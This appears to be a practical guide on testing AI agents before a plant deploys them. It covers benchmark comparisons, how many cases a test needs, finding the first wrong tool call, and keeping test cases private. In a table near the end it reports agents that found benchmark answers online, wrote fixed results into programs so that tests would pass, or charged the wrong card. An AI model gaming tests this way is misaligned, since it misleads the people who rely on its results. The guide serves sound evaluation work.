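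GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. Kimi K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so it would be the better choice if a program could check each attempt and discard the bad ones. An agent that makes real bookings can't discard a bad attempt so easily, so GPT-6 Astra would suit a plant better, provided that someone else handles the kinds of task it never passes.

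Success rates also varied between the five organisations. Claude Opus 5 completed 81% of the shop runs but only 50% of the hotel runs, where GPT-5.4 completed 68%. A model's average across other businesses may therefore not hold for a particular plant.

These results depend partly on the simulated user, which GPT-5.4-mini played. This user always cooperates and never changes its mind. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the user's messages, and the models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. People who reviewed a sample confirmed only about half of the flags. The tasks are also synthetic versions of confidential business cases, so they don't show how common each kind of request is in real companies.

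### Decide how many cases are enough

An agent that fails on 5% of alarms has a 0.95^n chance of passing all of n randomly chosen alarms, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. If an agent passes 59 random alarms without a failure, the plant can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the agent must pass 299 alarms without a failure. After n alarms with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

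Even a good agent can fail such a test by bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing 59 cases in a row. The plant can reduce this risk by testing more cases and allowing one failure:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

With 93 cases and one permitted failure, the same agent would pass 76% of the time. The plant has to choose the rule before the test, because adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the 95% meaningless.

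**Repeating a case doesn't replace a new one.** If the agent passes the worn-bearing case 59 times, the plant learns that it rarely fails on that case. It learns nothing about pumps with open work orders. Li and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty:

```
variance of the average score = (B + W / N) / M
```

M is the number of cases and N is the number of runs of each. B measures how much the success rate differs between cases, and W how much results vary between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only W, while more cases shrink both parts. The table shows the standard error of a 90% score, the typical distance between the measured and the true average, for two ways of spending 472 runs:

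| Pattern of failures | 59 cases, 8 runs each | 472 cases, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally likely in every case | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| The same tenth of cases always fails | 3.9 points | 1.4 points |

New cases are never worse for estimating the average, and they can be much better. Some real tests have found results close to the second pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small programming agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so the result varied for only 35.

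Repeated runs are still needed to check whether the agent is consistent. A plant with enough past alarms could run 299 cases once each and repeat a smaller group eight times. A plant with only 59 cases could run each one eight times and count it as passed only if all eight runs succeed. Passing all 59 would show that pass^8 is above 95%. This standard is very demanding, because an agent with an independent 1% chance of failure in each run would meet it less than 1% of the time.

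The cost of the runs is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. At that price, 472 runs would cost about $870, though the price depends heavily on the model and the length of the job. Paying planners to check the cases may well cost more.

A plant comparing two agents should give both the same cases and look at the difference on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons because they cancel out much of the variation in difficulty. Treating every repeated run as a separate case is a more serious mistake than not pairing. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, accounting for the repetition can more than triple the standard error.

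### Find the first wrong call

A failed run shows that something went wrong, but the plant can only fix it if it knows where. Here is part of the log of a failed pump run:

```
 1  get_alarm(A-7731)                → pump P-204, line 3
 4  get_failure_modes(...)           → bearing wear, part 004821
 6  check_stock(part 004812)         → 1 in stock      ← first wrong call
 9  reserve_part(part 004812)        → reserved
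10  create_work_order(part 004812)   → order created
```

The checker reports a wrong reservation and a wrong work order, but both come from the two digits the agent swapped in call 6. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding such errors, selects the step that introduced a mistake rather than later steps that repeat it. *FALAT* (2026) defines the decisive error as one whose correction would recover the final outcome, so an early mistake that the agent notices and repairs doesn't count.

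Sometimes the problem is a missing call. If the agent never looks for open work orders, every call in the log may still be valid. The tester should then mark the first write that depended on the missing information.

Reading long logs by hand is slow, and language models are not yet reliable at it. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models did very poorly at identifying the exact step where a run went wrong in Who&When, a benchmark for this task. The pump job is easier to check because most of its values come from known earlier results. A script can compare the part number in call 6 with the one from call 4 and flag the first difference. The script can't tell whether the agent misjudged a vibration pattern, so a maintenance engineer still has to read the runs that involve that judgment.

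The tester can confirm the diagnosis by restoring the data to its state just before call 6, correcting the part number, and letting the agent continue. The tester needs to do this several times, because the agent might succeed once by chance. If the agent usually succeeds with the corrected number, the swapped digits were the decisive error.

Li and colleagues used a program to sort failures and found that, on average, 80% involved a function error or a failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover. This probably overstates the role of such errors, because the program tests for them first and gives each run only one label. A run with both an unrecovered error and a wrong booking counts only as a function error.

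**Successful runs need reading too.** Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of their runs for suspicious behaviour, and people checked a sample of what it found. Several of the problems they report could also occur in a plant:

| Found in the logs | Possible equivalent in the pump job |
|---|---|
| In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online | the agent finds the planner's old work order for the same alarm |
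| Agents wrote plausible fixed results into programs to pass the tests | the agent enters a typical vibration limit without reading the manual |
| An agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card | the agent charges the part to the wrong department |
| Roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file | the copy of the maintenance system rejects a valid request |

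The first two can turn a failure into a pass, and the last can make a good agent look bad. As the credit card example shows, a pass rate alone isn't enough for acceptance because some failures do far more harm than others. The plant should count wrong shutdowns separately and might reject an agent after a single one, even if its overall success rate is acceptable.

The first error message in a log is a poor guide to the error that made the run fail. On two of the benchmarks, almost every completed run included at least one failed function call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that corrected such a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that did not.

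### Keep some cases private

Developers improve an agent by studying its failures, so after a few rounds it may work well only on the cases they have seen. The plant should therefore divide its cases before development begins. It gives one part, with the answers, to the developers or the supplier. It keeps the other part, which should include the random sample for the acceptance decision, and runs the test itself.

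Answers can leak by accident. One τ-bench agent's worked examples included test tasks, which came to light only after Kapoor and colleagues had paid for the runs. A supplier might make the same mistake by copying real alarms into the agent's instructions. A simple precaution is to search the instructions and any training data for the alarm and pump numbers of the private cases.

The agent must not be able to reach the answers either. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps its agents away from the private test data, has a separate agent calculate the scores, and uses another to inspect every run for cheating. For the pump, it is enough to store the checker and expected results on a machine that none of the agent's functions can access.

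Private test cases become less useful with repeated use. If the plant tells the supplier which alarms failed, it should treat those alarms as development cases from then on. Even without such feedback, repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing all 59 cases in a random sample, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such tests, even if each uses new cases. The plant should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace used cases with recent alarms.

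The old cases are still useful after the agent starts work. Anthropic recommends keeping tasks that an agent has mastered as a regression test, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without notice. A plant that reruns its old cases every week, and after every change to its own functions, has a good chance of noticing such a replacement before the agent makes a mistake such as booking the wrong shutdown.
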